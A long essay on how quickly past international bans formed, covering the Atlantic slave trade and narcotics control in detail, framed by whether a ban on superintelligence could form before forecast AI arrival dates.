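# How fast international bans have formed, and whether one on superintelligence could form before forecast AI arrival dates

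## What counts as a prohibition regime and how its speed is measured

An international ban is an agreement among governments to forbid some activity across borders and, usually, to punish it at home. Governments have agreed to ban the slave trade, narcotics, chemical weapons, landmines, aircraft hijacking and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Campaigners and some researchers now want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task.

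Some forecasts leave only one to five years for a ban to form before the arrival of AI that could escape human control. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if there is no slowdown. The round-up of forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a prediction of superintelligence by 2030 and the views of many sceptics.

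People who call bans slow and people who call them fast are often timing different things, so their views conflict less than they seem to. Bans have a reputation for taking decades. Some writers therefore think that ratifying and implementing an AI treaty will be infeasible in the short to medium term, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the proposals. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), an essay on the global governance of AI, holds that major change in the institutions of world order requires a crisis. But it also says that governments sometimes act swiftly, and gives the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as an example.

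### Nadelmann's definition

The usual name for the subject comes from the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann. *Global prohibition regimes* (Nadelmann, 1990) studied norms that forbid an activity in both international law and national criminal law, and that apply to private persons as well as governments. Its examples include piracy, slavery, counterfeiting, drug trafficking, hijacking and the killing of endangered species. A prohibition regime is a set of international rules and national criminal laws that forbid an activity to states, companies or individuals, with some means of enforcement. A declaration that no national law backs up does not qualify, and neither do laws against murder, because every country punishes it without needing a treaty.

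Nadelmann found two main reasons governments pursue international prohibitions. The first is that states policing alone or in pairs fail to control crimes that cross borders. As Gardner (2015) explains in *Channeling Unilateralism*, states generally cannot enforce their laws outside their own territory, so an offender can evade prosecution as long as some other state is unable or unwilling to act. The second reason is moral and emotional. Nadelmann lists motives such as religious belief, humanitarian sentiment, fear, prejudice and the compulsion to proselytise. These can operate even where a government stands to gain no money or power.

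Nadelmann also described a common path for these regimes, quoted at length in the reading notes *Nadelman* (2008). Most societies accept the activity at first. Then jurists, religious groups and other "moral entrepreneurs" recast it as an evil and agitate for every state to make it a crime. Criminal laws and conventions spread, and in some cases the activity finally shrinks to a small scale in obscure places. Many regimes never reach that last stage. Nadelmann argues that success depends less on how committed a regime's supporters are than on how vulnerable the activity is to policing, which new technology can make easier or harder. The date a ban formed can therefore be much earlier than the date it started working, if it ever did.

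A strict reading of the definition excludes some of the best-known agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first cut production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals rather than ending it. *Regulating Global Security*, a collection of case studies that takes Nadelmann as its starting point, handles this with a scale of five types. Strong prohibition regimes sharply reduce the forbidden activity. Weak ones make it a crime in much of the world, but weak states, defiant states and criminal organisations continue it. Regulatory regimes, also strong or weak, set conditions on an activity without forbidding it, and "nonregimes" are matters that governments discuss as global security problems without reaching any multilateral agreement. The looser cases are worth timing too, because a limit on superintelligence might be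 a ceiling or a licence. One of the draft treaties that *International Agreements on AI Safety* discusses has a "global compute cap" in its title, meaning a worldwide limit on the computing power used for advanced AI.

### How a treaty comes to bind

Most bans start with a campaign. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) call the people who start one "norm entrepreneurs" and argue that once these people persuade a critical mass of states, others follow much more readily. They estimate that this tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have accepted the norm, but acknowledge that nobody has a theory that predicts when it will come.

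Formal talks begin when governments agree to negotiate a text. They end in adoption, which the glossary of South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines as the formal act by which the negotiating parties establish the form and content of a treaty. The parties may do this by voting, initialling or signing. Adoption fixes the text but does not by itself oblige anyone to obey it. Signature usually signals that a government intends to join. A government formally consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, in many countries after a vote in the legislature. Some treaties also let a government consent by signature alone, which is called a definitive signature. A treaty usually binds the states that have ratified it only once enough of them have done so, and the date this happens is its entry into force.

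The wait between a treaty's adoption and its entry into force can be long and is hard to predict. In April 2013 the UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons and needed 50 ratifications to enter into force. Palitha Kohona, a former head of the UN Treaty Section, would not say when that would happen in a news agency report that month, IPS's *Arms Trade Treaty May Take Years to Be Legally Binding* (2013). The treaty entered into force in December 2014, about 20 months after its adoption.

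That is about typical. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a table by an advocacy group that works on intellectual property, covers 50 agreements. For the 21 that do not mainly concern intellectual property, the median time from agreement to entry into force is 1.86 years. The mean is 3.42 years, so a few very slow treaties must be raising it. Both figures make treaties look somewhat faster than they are, because they leave out agreements that never enter into force. Negotiators can get around the wait through provisional application, covered in a United Nations handbook on the closing clauses of treaties, under which states start applying a treaty before it is in force.

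A treaty in force binds governments but does not yet bind smugglers or companies. *Beyond punitive prohibition* describes the UN drug conventions, for example, as "non-self-executing", meaning that each party must pass its own laws before the rules apply to anyone on its territory. Governments concluded the most recent of these conventions in December 1988, and it entered into force in November 1990. It requires parties to legislate on money laundering, the confiscation of assets, extradition and the trade in precursor chemicals. The parties must then enforce those laws through police, inspectors, prosecutions and sanctions, and some do much less than they promised. Gardner points out that treaties against cross-border crime help only to the extent that the parties comply with them.

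### Three intervals

With so many steps, "how long did it take?" has several honest answers. Three are useful enough to have names.

The campaign interval is the number of years from the first organised campaign for a ban to enforcement that works against the main offenders. The negotiation interval runs from the start of formal talks on a text to its signature or adoption. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, by the economists Moser and Rose, times 88 regional trade agreements in the same way, from the start of talks to their conclusion. The shock interval runs from a shock to the signature or adoption of the ban. A shock is a sudden, widely noticed event that changes what governments are willing to agree to.

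An invented ban on a toxic industrial solvent shows how far apart the three can lie.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1950 | Doctors found a league to abolish the solvent |
| March 1979 | Governments open formal talks on a treaty |
| June 1983 | A factory fire releases the solvent over a city and kills 3,000 people |
| March 1984 | Governments sign the treaty |
| May 1986 | The treaty enters into force |
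| March 1990 | Inspectors confirm that the largest producers have stopped |

The campaign interval is 40 years, the negotiation interval is 5 years, and the shock interval is 9 months. A pessimist about treaties could cite the 40 years and an optimist the 9 months, both using correct dates.

These figures measure different things. Governments took nine months to close a deal that their diplomats had been drafting for more than four years, so that figure would be a poor guide to how fast they could agree on a treaty from scratch after a similar disaster. The forty years include a long stretch in which no government was trying, so that figure is little use for estimating how fast governments can go once they do try. For anyone who faces a deadline, measuring only to signature stops too early, because factories in the example go on making the solvent for up to six years after the signing.

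Real treaties show the same spread. A speaker in the Canadian Parliament, quoted on openparliament.ca, dated the first discussions of a treaty on the conventional arms trade to 2000–2002. The speaker said ten years of work followed, then intensive negotiations in 2012–13, then three more years as the treaty came into force and countries began to meet its obligations. By this account, the intensive negotiations took about one year of a process that lasted roughly fifteen.

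### What distorts the comparison

How quickly a ban appears to have formed depends on the start date chosen. Finnemore and Sikkink's account of women's suffrage shows the same problem, though that campaign sought a right rather than a ban. They count more than eighty years from the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 to 1930, when twenty states had adopted women's suffrage. But they date the international campaign only from 1904, when advocates founded an international association, and from then the same result took 26 years. The gap between possible start dates is smaller for autonomous weapons. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control had been raising concern since 2004, according to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, but other advocacy organisations virtually ignored it until 2012, and the coalition that campaigns for a ban started work in April 2013. Counting from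 the "first organised campaign" narrows the choice without settling it, since people can disagree about whether a small committee is a campaign. Where a rival date would change the answer, it is better to give both dates.

End dates also vary, often because definitions of a prohibition regime do. The international drug control regime dates from the early twentieth century, but Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter argue in *Change is Possible* that its key principle until 1961 was regulation rather than prohibition. A historian who counts regulation as the end point will therefore choose a date decades earlier than one who requires a ban.

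A more serious problem is that the sample leaves out bans that never formed. Many of the people who fought slavery and campaigned for women's suffrage also organised a powerful temperance movement, but Finnemore and Sikkink note that it never reached a tipping point. Other causes never get a campaign. In *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks*, Carpenter (2007) asked humanitarian practitioners why one such cause, the stigma against children born of wartime rape, had drawn so little advocacy. An agreed treaty may also never enter into force. According to the UIA, which catalogues international organisations, only 43 of 53 inter-American treaties had entered into force by July 1984, although some of the other ten may have been new.

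Leaving out failed campaigns can greatly distort an estimate. Suppose a hundred campaigns begin, ten win a ban after exactly five years, and the other ninety never win one. The average for the bans that formed is five years, but a new campaign of the same kind has only a one-in-ten chance of winning a ban within five years. The chance of success therefore has to be estimated separately from the time success takes. For campaigns still under way, the time elapsed so far is only a minimum.

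People at the time are not reliable judges of which causes are hopeless. Oxfam's *What explains advocacy success in setting global agendas* reports that a global treaty on tobacco control struck observers as highly unrealistic even a few years before its adoption. The current opinion that an AI treaty is infeasible is therefore weak evidence, although most causes that look hopeless probably are hopeless.

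Finally, signing a treaty differs from enforcing it, and even specialists confuse the steps. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states ratified the landmine treaty in December 1997, but nearly all of them only signed it that month, and it entered into force in March 1999. They also call a state "critical" if the aim of a norm suffers without it. By that test, a country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them. The states that matter most are usually possessor states, those that have, make or profit from the thing to be banned. A ban can quickly gain a hundred signatures from countries that never had the thing without reducing its supply.

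For these reasons, a number of years means little on its own. A fair comparison needs the same facts about every ban: the three intervals and the events that start and end them, who opposed the ban, how it was verified, and what it left out. The most important opponents are the possessor states and the hegemon, the state powerful enough at the time to set rules and press others to follow them. Verification covers the declarations, inspections and monitoring that let parties check each other's compliance. If the solvent treaty had exempted military uses and allowed the largest producer to stay outside, the nine months would still be correct, but they would measure how fast governments can agree to a much more limited ban.

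## The Atlantic slave trade, 1787 to 1867

The campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the standard example of a slow ban. It lasted about eighty years, from the founding of an abolition committee in London in 1787 to the end of the trade to Cuba in about 1867. SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, which draws on a database of some 36,000 voyages, estimates that about 12.5 million captives left Africa between 1501 and 1866 and that about 10.7 million survived to land, mainly in the Americas.

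### From a committee to the first search treaties

The London committee first sought to end Britain's own slave trade, which alone took twenty years. British ships carried 52 per cent of the captives who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. A petition drive in 1791–92 gathered about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men (Kaufmann and Pape, *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, 1999). The House of Commons passed an abolition bill in 1792, but the Lords shelved it. The French Revolution then made conservatives fear reform of any kind, and further bills failed in six of the years between 1795 and 1805. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. A US ban on importing captives took effect in 1808, the first year the Constitution allowed one.

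During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could stop foreign slave ships without their governments' consent, because the law of nations let a country at war search merchant ships for enemy vessels and contraband. British courts used that right to condemn dozens of American, French, Spanish and Portuguese slave ships between 1807 and 1815, according to a Boston Review essay on the international courts that followed. Once the wars ended, a British captain could not legally stop a foreign merchant ship without its government's permission unless he suspected piracy.

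Britain needed other countries' agreement to end their slave trades. In the summer of 1814, three-quarters of a million Britons, about one in sixteen, signed petitions against a peace treaty that let France keep trading slaves. At the Congress of Vienna in 1815, the European powers condemned the trade as "repugnant to the principles of humanity and universal morality". They set no date for ending it and provided no means of enforcement, so the declaration did not create a prohibition regime. British diplomats got further by dealing with one country at a time. Using threats, moral argument and cash payments, they persuaded Spain and Portugal in 1817 and the Netherlands in 1818 to sign treaties that restricted or banned the trade and let each party's warships search the other's merchant ships.

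### How the mixed courts worked

The treaties also created permanent international courts, a century before the League of Nations set up the court that most lawyers consider the first. A naval captain who caught a suspected slave ship took it to a "mixed court" in a port such as Freetown, Havana or Rio de Janeiro. If the ship was Spanish, one British and one Spanish judge heard the case. If they disagreed, a lottery decided whether a British or a Spanish arbitrator would cast the deciding vote. A court that ruled against the ship freed the captives and auctioned the ship, and the two governments and the capturing crew shared the proceeds. The court could not punish the slave traders, who were tried in their own country, if at all.

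These courts heard more than 600 cases, over 500 of them in Freetown. In the peak years, as many as one slave ship in five or six came before them, and they condemned the vast majority of these. They freed almost 80,000 people, only about 4 per cent of the two million whom slavers took from Africa after 1825. The threat of capture also raised insurance costs and may have kept some ships at home, though nobody knows how many.

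Part of the weakness came from the wording of the treaties. Portugal at first gave up only the trade north of the equator, which left the route from Angola to Brazil legal. Under the early treaties, a court could not condemn a ship without captives on board, even if it was plainly equipped for slaving. Each court also had jurisdiction only over ships flying certain flags. In 1834 the Anglo-Brazilian court in Rio declined to hear the case of the *Maria da Gloria* because the ship was Portuguese. It had about 400 captives on board. A British lieutenant had to sail it back across the Atlantic to the Anglo-Portuguese court in Freetown, and 78 of the captives died on the way.

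The greater weakness was that some countries stayed out. France never joined the mixed courts. It agreed to mutual searches with Britain in 1831, but British seizures of French ships caused so much anger that the two governments suspended the agreement in 1845. The United States refused any such treaty until 1862. A slaver who feared arrest under a Spanish flag could therefore switch to an American one. Because changing flags was easy, the right to search ships from nine out of ten maritime countries would have stopped far less than nine-tenths of the trade.

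### Landings before and after each ban

Britain's withdrawal from the trade in 1807 changed who carried the captives much more than how many crossed. The table gives the average number of captives leaving Africa each year, calculated from SlaveVoyages' totals for 25-year periods.

| Period | All carriers | British | Portuguese and Brazilian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1776–1800 | 80,300 | 29,900 | 26,900 | 300 |
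| 1801–1825 | 75,100 | 11,400 | 46,400 | 6,700 |
| 1826–1850 | 70,800 | 0 | 52,000 | 16,000 |

If people survived the voyage at the same rate in these years as over the whole history of the trade, about 69,000 landed each year in the first period, 64,000 in the second and 61,000 in the third. Kaufmann and Pape, who relied on older estimates, describe a bigger fall, from about 77,000 a year in the 1790s to 52,500 a year between 1811 and 1850. Even on their figures, two-thirds of the trade continued for more than forty years after the largest carrier left it.

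Brazil was the largest market. *População e imigração no Brasil (1808-1920)* (Botelho, 2025) gives the SlaveVoyages estimates of captives landed there each year.

| Year | Captives landed in Brazil |
|---|---|
| 1829 | 76,145 |
| 1830 | 51,624 |
| 1831 | 5,877 |
| 1832 | 9,398 |
| 1834 | 18,904 |
| 1837 | 62,021 |
| 1845 | 23,796 |
| 1848 | 66,336 |
| 1849 | 60,682 |
| 1850 | 34,239 |
| 1851 | 6,014 |
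| 1852 | 984 |
| 1853 | 0 |

Brazil agreed with Britain in 1826 to make the trade illegal from 1830, and it passed its own law against the trade in November 1831. Landings had already collapsed by then. Botelho attributes the lull of 1831 to 1834 to fear that the treaty would take effect. Traders returned once they saw that it would not, and by 1837 landings were above the 1830 level. Brazilians described the 1831 law as *para inglês ver*, "for the English to see", according to RioOnWatch's *Research Indicates that Rio Received Two Million Enslaved Africans*. About 780,000 captives landed in Brazil between 1832 and 1850, all illegally. The ban did not succeed until nearly twenty years after the law passed.

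### Why Britain persisted for sixty years

Kaufmann and Pape chose this case because they think it was the most expensive moral campaign any state has waged abroad in modern times. They estimate that it cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years, and that Britain lost some 5,000 lives. Spending on ships, diplomats and courts came to only 0.05 per cent of national income. Most of the rest was business Britain gave up, including slave trading itself (0.55 per cent) and exports to its West Indian colonies (0.54 per cent). These larger sums depend on assumptions about how trade would have gone without the campaign, so they are much less certain than the direct spending. The damage to sugar is easier to see, as British colonies' share of world production fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850.

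Self-interest explains little of Britain's campaign against the trade. The naval bases Britain gained in West Africa were far from its main sea routes. West Indian planters were the only sizeable British group that stood to gain from cutting off rival planters' labour, and they had lost their political influence by the late 1830s. Kaufmann and Pape also doubt that the spread of humanitarian ideas between countries had much effect. They found that contacts between British, French and American abolitionists achieved very little, and that the British connection harmed the cause in France.

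Kaufmann and Pape explain the campaign by domestic politics. The core of the antislavery movement was the Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as one part of a national corruption for which God would punish England. They were never close to a majority, but after the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21 per cent of voters, and the two main parties finished between 4 and 16 percentage points apart in the elections from 1835 to 1857. In 1841 a Whig government fell after it proposed to let in slave-grown sugar on equal terms. For most politicians it was safer to continue the campaign than to drop it. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of alliance a "saintly logroll", in which a party takes on a moral minority's costly programme because it needs the legitimacy, even though the minority will not reliably support it on anything else.

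The theory comes from a single case, and Kaufmann and Pape accept that this case cannot show how widely the theory applies. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a separate study by Gwee and Tan of British parliamentary votes on ending the naval patrols, which found that ideology was the main factor behind support for the patrols. That supports the view that moral conviction kept the patrols going, and fits less well with the idea that politicians mostly went along out of electoral caution. Habit probably helped too, since the Foreign Office had run a Slave Trade Department since 1821.

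None of this gave Britain power over other governments. The United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil had all agreed in principle by 1826 to end the trade, but Kaufmann and Pape found that none would accept terms that could keep slavers from using its flag. In 1841 Britain claimed a right to board ships flying the American flag only to check that they were entitled to it, but backed down after fierce American protests. France left the trade for good in 1848, when a revolutionary government freed the slaves in French colonies, but British pressure had little to do with it.

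Britain had more success with weaker states. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships without Portugal's consent, on a legal argument that Boston Review calls "a bit of a stretch". Portugal protested, and war seemed possible. Within three years Portugal had signed a treaty with fewer loopholes, and the slave trade under its flag dropped sharply.

### Force and the collapse of the Brazilian trade

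Britain tried the same approach on Brazil in 1845, when Brazil moved to end its treaty commitments. Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act, which let the navy seize Brazilian slave ships and bring them before British courts. The act failed at first. Landings of enslaved people in Brazil nearly tripled between 1845 and 1848, although Britain now kept about thirty ships off West Africa, three times as many as before 1835. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, describes a growing international consensus against slavery from the mid-1840s, the same period in which landings rose.

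In June 1850 British warships went further, entering Brazilian harbours, burning slave ships and depots on shore, and exchanging fire with a fort. Brazil then passed the Eusébio de Queirós law, a new ban that its officials enforced. *O contrabando de escravos para São Paulo* (Boccia and Malerbi, 1977) dates the law to 4 September. Landings of enslaved people were 90 per cent lower in 1851 than in 1849. Fewer than a thousand people were landed in 1852, and none in 1853.

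The trade collapsed less cleanly than the totals suggest. Boccia and Malerbi argue that Africans kept arriving in large numbers for some years after 1850, which is hard to reconcile with the newer yearly estimates. *Commenders in the illegal trafficking of africans in Rio de Janeiro (1850-1852)*, a study of a criminal case against two planters, finds that the effort to end the trade wavered in its first two years. The planter Joaquim Souza Breves, whose ships had landed 4,388 captives on his estates since 1837, was still trafficking Africans in 1852, when the *Camargo* landed people near Angra dos Reis, as the Slave Wrecks Project's *The Camargo* recounts.

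British and Brazilian statesmen both claimed credit for ending the trade, and historians still disagree about who deserves it. The British navy could not police every Brazilian beach, so enforcement by Brazil was essential. Brazil also had little foreign support left on the issue. One of its leaders told the legislature that every other nation had accepted the treaty system, then asked, "Can we resist the torrent? I think not." But Brazil had left its old law unenforced for almost nineteen years and passed the new one within about three months of the British attacks. A slow change in Brazilian opinion does not explain that timing. The attacks seem to have pushed a government already isolated by the treaties into acting.

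Brazil's three months, like the nine months in the solvent example, came after long preparation. By 1850 Britain had spent more than three decades building up treaties, courts and patrols, and Brazil had already accepted in law that the trade was wrong. Force did not work everywhere, and *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the same history that liberal states should use it sparingly.

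### Cuba and the American flag

Britain could not use force as freely against the Cuban slave trade as against Brazil's, because it risked a large war with the United States rather than a small one with Brazil. After 1850 slavers took another 226,000 people from Africa, nearly all in what SlaveVoyages classes as the Spanish trade. In 1858 the British navy began searching for slavers in Cuban waters, much as it had off Brazil. The American reaction was so harsh that British ministers feared the United States might seize Cuba, and they withdrew the ships.

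By the 1860s the only remaining Atlantic slave trade was to Cuba, and most of its ships flew the American flag. In April 1862, during the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln's government signed a treaty with Britain that allowed each country to search the other's ships and set up mixed courts. After that, no major flag protected slave ships from British patrols. Officials in Cuba also began to enforce the law on shore, and SlaveVoyages dates Spain's ending of the trade to 1867.

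### The intervals, and whether slow ships explain them

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | London committee, 1787 | End of the Cuban trade, 1867 | 80 years |
| Negotiation, declaration only | Talks in 1814 | Vienna declaration, 1815 | About 1 year |
| Negotiation, first search treaties | Talks in 1814 | Treaties with Spain and Portugal, 1817 | About 3 years |
| Negotiation, until the United States joined | Talks in 1814 | Anglo-American treaty, 1862 | 48 years |
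| Shock, Brazil only | Naval attacks, June 1850 | Brazilian law, September 1850 | About 3 months |

The campaign could also be dated from 1783, when Quakers petitioned Parliament, which would make it four years longer. Counting from 1814, when Britain first pressed other governments for a general ban, gives 53 years. No single shock produced the wider ban, so there is no interval from shock to ban to measure.

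Slow communication in the age of sail explains only a small part of the eighty years, so it is a weak reason to dismiss this case today. If a letter from London to Rio and its reply took four months, ten complete exchanges would take three years and four months. The committee spent the first twenty years persuading a Parliament that sat in the same city. Governments moved fast with the same ships and mail when they were willing or frightened. Brazil passed its law about three months after the attacks. The treaty of 1862 took 48 days from signature in Washington to the exchange of ratifications in London, after the United States had refused a similar treaty for more than forty years. The Senate approved it unanimously, at a time when most of the slave states had left the Union.

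Landings of enslaved Africans in Brazil were more than three times as high in 1848, when Britain had about thirty ships off West Africa, as in 1834, when it had fewer than ten. Slow ships made slavers harder to catch, and long patrols exposed crews to tropical disease. By 1850 the navy had started entering harbours it had previously left alone, though its ships had not suddenly become faster.

Ending the trade took eighty years mainly because of resistance, only part of which was about profit. In Brazil and Cuba, planters wanted labour and traders made money supplying it. France and the United States objected mainly to British warships stopping their vessels, and many people in both countries suspected that Britain wanted control of the seas. The United States had banned slave imports since 1808, yet its refusal to allow searches protected slavers bound for Brazil and Cuba. Britain also caused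 some of the delay. Until the early 1830s it focused more on slavery in its own colonies than on other countries' trade. In 1846 Parliament removed the duties that had kept slave-grown sugar expensive in Britain, and the number of slaves landed in Brazil more than doubled that year.

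## Narcotics, 1906 to 1961

Campaigners against opium took about ninety years to get a treaty banning nearly all non-medical use of narcotics, and illegal heroin sales were rising again within a decade of the treaty. The United States, which had long obstructed Britain's campaign against the slave trade, led the campaign against opium, and British India was the largest exporter of the drug.

### From the anti-opium societies to Shanghai

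Opium is the dried juice of a poppy. Chemists extract morphine from it and make heroin from morphine. Cocaine comes from the leaves of the coca bush. According to *The Historical Foundations of the Narcotic Drug Control Regime* (Buxton, 2008), Christian groups in Britain and India had campaigned against the opium trade for more than thirty years before the United States took an interest at the start of the twentieth century. The campaign therefore began in about 1870.

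The groups had little success, largely because colonial governments depended on income from opium. Paoli and colleagues report that in 1905–06 opium sales supplied 16 per cent of tax revenue in French Indochina and the Dutch East Indies, 20 per cent in Siam (now Thailand) and 53 per cent in British Malaya. A British royal commission set up in the 1890s also concluded that most Indian users took opium in moderation and without obvious harm.

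The United States had much less to lose. When it took the Philippines from Spain in 1898, it acquired a network of opium shops, and the American governor at first planned to keep them open and spend the proceeds on schools. Charles Brent, the Episcopal bishop of Manila, and the missionary leader Wilbur Crafts persuaded Washington to phase out sales instead. They then argued that the Philippine ban would fail unless other countries cut the supply, and in 1906 the campaign for an international conference began.

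In 1906, without waiting for an international agreement, China's imperial court ordered farmers to stop growing opium poppies in stages over nine years. Britain agreed to cut Indian exports to China by a tenth each year from 1908, provided Chinese output fell at the same rate, and China let British inspectors travel anywhere in the country to check. Chinese output fell from 35,400 tonnes in 1906 to 4,000 tonnes in 1911, according to figures presented at The Hague. Paoli and colleagues partly credit public opinion, since many Chinese had come to see opium as a tool of foreign oppression. The success did not last after the empire fell, and by about 1915 warlords were encouraging the trade so that they could tax it.

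Thirteen countries attended the International Opium Commission in Shanghai in February 1909. According to *This day in history the Shanghai Opium Commission 1909* (2009), an article by the UN drugs office (UNODC), most of the colonial powers came because their delegates could only give advice, and some countries began reforms beforehand so that they would have progress to report. The Americans wanted prohibition and the British wanted regulation. The nine nonbinding resolutions were a compromise that called for the "gradual suppression" of opium smoking.

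### The Hague Convention and the peace treaties

Twelve countries met at The Hague in December 1911 and signed the first binding drug treaty on 23 January 1912. They agreed to pass laws confining morphine and cocaine to "medical and legitimate purposes". They also promised to suppress opium smoking but set no deadline, and they did not limit how much opium farmers could grow. The American delegates proposed letting countries search each other's ships for contraband opium, much as Britain had once proposed for slaves, but the other delegations refused.

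Germany, which had a large drug industry, did the most to delay the treaty. Its delegates argued that if only some countries controlled manufacturing, the business would move to those that did not. The argument was reasonable, since Switzerland made drugs and had not attended, but it also suited a government that wanted to postpone controls. With French and Portuguese support, Germany got the conference to seek the signatures of 34 absent countries before anyone ratified. Even then, the treaty would bind nobody until three months after the last signatory ratified it.

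Two more conferences followed, in 1913 and 1914. The 1913 conference formally told the Swiss government that it was wrong to think its cooperation would be almost valueless. In June 1914 the delegates agreed that countries that had ratified the treaty could sign a separate protocol to put it into force among themselves. The conference closed three days before the assassination at Sarajevo that led to the First World War. Only the United States, China, the Netherlands, Honduras and Norway used the protocol during the war.

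The peace settlement of 1919 broke the deadlock. Under Article 295 of the Treaty of Versailles, ratifying the treaty also counted as ratifying the Hague Convention and signing the 1914 protocol. Each country then had twelve months to pass the necessary laws. The Allies put similar clauses in their treaties with Austria, Bulgaria, Hungary and Turkey. Paoli and colleagues credit Britain with insisting on the clause, and doubt that the convention would otherwise have entered into force generally.

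Twelve states became bound by the International Opium Convention on 10 January 1920, the day the Treaty of Versailles took effect, according to the Dutch government's list of parties (Verdragenbank, *International Opium Convention*). They included Germany, France and Japan, none of which had ratified the convention separately. The counts below come from *The International Opium Convention, 1912, and Subsequent Relative Papers* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1921).

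| Date | Countries that had ratified, directly or through a peace treaty | Countries bound |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1915 | 17 | 5 |
| May 1919 | 19 | 7 |
| May 1921 | 41 | 38 |

The 1921 figures count India and four British dominions separately from Britain. Without them, 33 countries were bound, still almost five times as many as two years earlier. By the mid-1920s the total was close to 60, according to UNODC's *The 1912 Hague International Opium Convention* (2009).

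The clause worked quickly because the convention was already written and governments wanted peace for other reasons. Several of them, including Britain, had also tightened drug laws at home during the war. But the clause did not bind countries outside the peace settlement, including some important ones. Persia (now Iran) and Russia, both opium producers, signed the convention but never ratified it. Switzerland joined in 1925. Turkey, another large opium producer, never ratified its original peace treaty and joined the convention only in 1933.

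### From trade licences to a general ban

The new League of Nations took over supervision of the Hague convention in 1920. It set up an advisory committee with members from eight governments, most of which still earned money from opium. Later treaties gradually filled the gaps in the convention.

| Date | Agreement | In force | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1909 | Shanghai resolutions | Not binding | The principle of gradually suppressing opium smoking |
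| January 1912 | Hague Convention | February 1915, for three countries | A duty to confine morphine and cocaine to medical and legitimate use |
| February 1925 | Geneva agreement on prepared opium | July 1926 | Government monopolies on opium for smoking |
| February 1925 | Geneva convention | September 1928 | Licences for international trade, and the first controls on cannabis |
| July 1931 | Limitation convention | July 1933 | Yearly limits on drug manufacture |
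| June 1936 | Trafficking convention | October 1939 | Prison sentences for traffickers |
| March 1961 | Single Convention | December 1964 | A ban on non-medical production, trade and use |

The need for trade licences was plain by 1925. According to the preamble to the League of Nations' *Second Opium Conference Convention* (1925), smuggling and abuse "still continue on a great scale". Much of the supply came from established drug companies. In 1925 the Swiss firm Sandoz exported more than 1,300 kilograms of morphine to a Japanese company that had no record of receiving it. Under the convention, an exporter needed a certificate from the buyer's government and an authorisation from its own. A Permanent Central Board compared the figures governments sent in, but it started work only in 1929. Bayer and Ghodse (1999) report that at least 100 tonnes of manufactured opiates and cocaine passed into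 the illegal trade between 1925 and 1929.

Licences did not stop countries from making more drugs than patients needed. The 1931 convention therefore required each government to estimate its medical and scientific needs a year ahead. A new international body reviewed the estimates and supplied figures for governments that sent none. A country that reached its limit had to stop making or importing the drug. Negotiators finished the convention in under seven weeks, with the League's staff and statistics already in place. But it let governments leave out their colonies and did not limit opium farming.

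The Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland, which had strong drug industries, had opposed the controls on manufacturing. Producer countries resisted limits on their crops for longer. A 1953 protocol offered seven of them the exclusive right to export legal opium in return for strict reporting and inspection. Bayer and Ghodse judge that it never became an important treaty in its own right, though its rules on farming went into the Single Convention.

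Colonial opium monopolies survived every treaty signed before the Second World War. In 1939 governments still ran them in nine Asian territories, including Burma, Hong Kong and French Indochina. War and independence ended most of them. Britain banned opium smoking in its Asian colonies in 1943, when Japan occupied several of them. Newly independent Indonesia closed the Dutch monopoly, France ended legal sales in Indochina in 1950, and Thailand followed in 1959. By the time governments signed the Single Convention in 1961, the colonial powers no longer had opium revenue in Asia to defend.

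The Single Convention replaced most of the earlier treaties and extended full controls to cannabis and coca leaf. But it let countries ask for long transition periods, which ended in 1979 for opium and 1989 for cannabis and coca leaf. By 2005 it had 180 parties.

### What American sponsorship achieved

The United States brought about the Shanghai and Hague conferences and kept prohibition on the agenda for half a century, but it could not make the colonial powers close their opium monopolies. Its position at The Hague was also weak because it had no general drug law of its own until 1914. In 1925 the American delegates demanded that countries grow only as much opium as medicine required. When the others refused, the Americans walked out, followed by the Chinese, and the United States never joined that year's convention.

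Buxton argues that staying outside the League helped the United States, because European governments made concessions on drugs to keep it involved. The United States also signed policing agreements with 22 countries, which let it pursue traffickers without waiting for a new treaty. Its influence grew after 1945, when it was much stronger than the old colonial powers, but the Single Convention was still less strict than it wanted.

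### Whether the early treaties worked

The treaties had their clearest effect on legal drug companies. According to Buxton, legal heroin production fell from about 9 tonnes in 1926 to 1 tonne in 1931, and Paoli and colleagues put it at 60 kilograms a year by 1949. They explain that the League could embarrass large companies by publicising suspicious shipments, and that doctors increasingly saw heroin as useless. By 1934–35 the Permanent Central Board judged that legal manufacture of opiates and cocaine had fallen to roughly the level of medical demand.

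Criminals took over much of the business the companies gave up. Secret and semi-legal factories opened in Turkey and Bulgaria in the late 1920s, and by the mid-1930s most illegal production had moved to Asia, above all China. Dealers also switched from opium to heroin, which was stronger and easier to hide.

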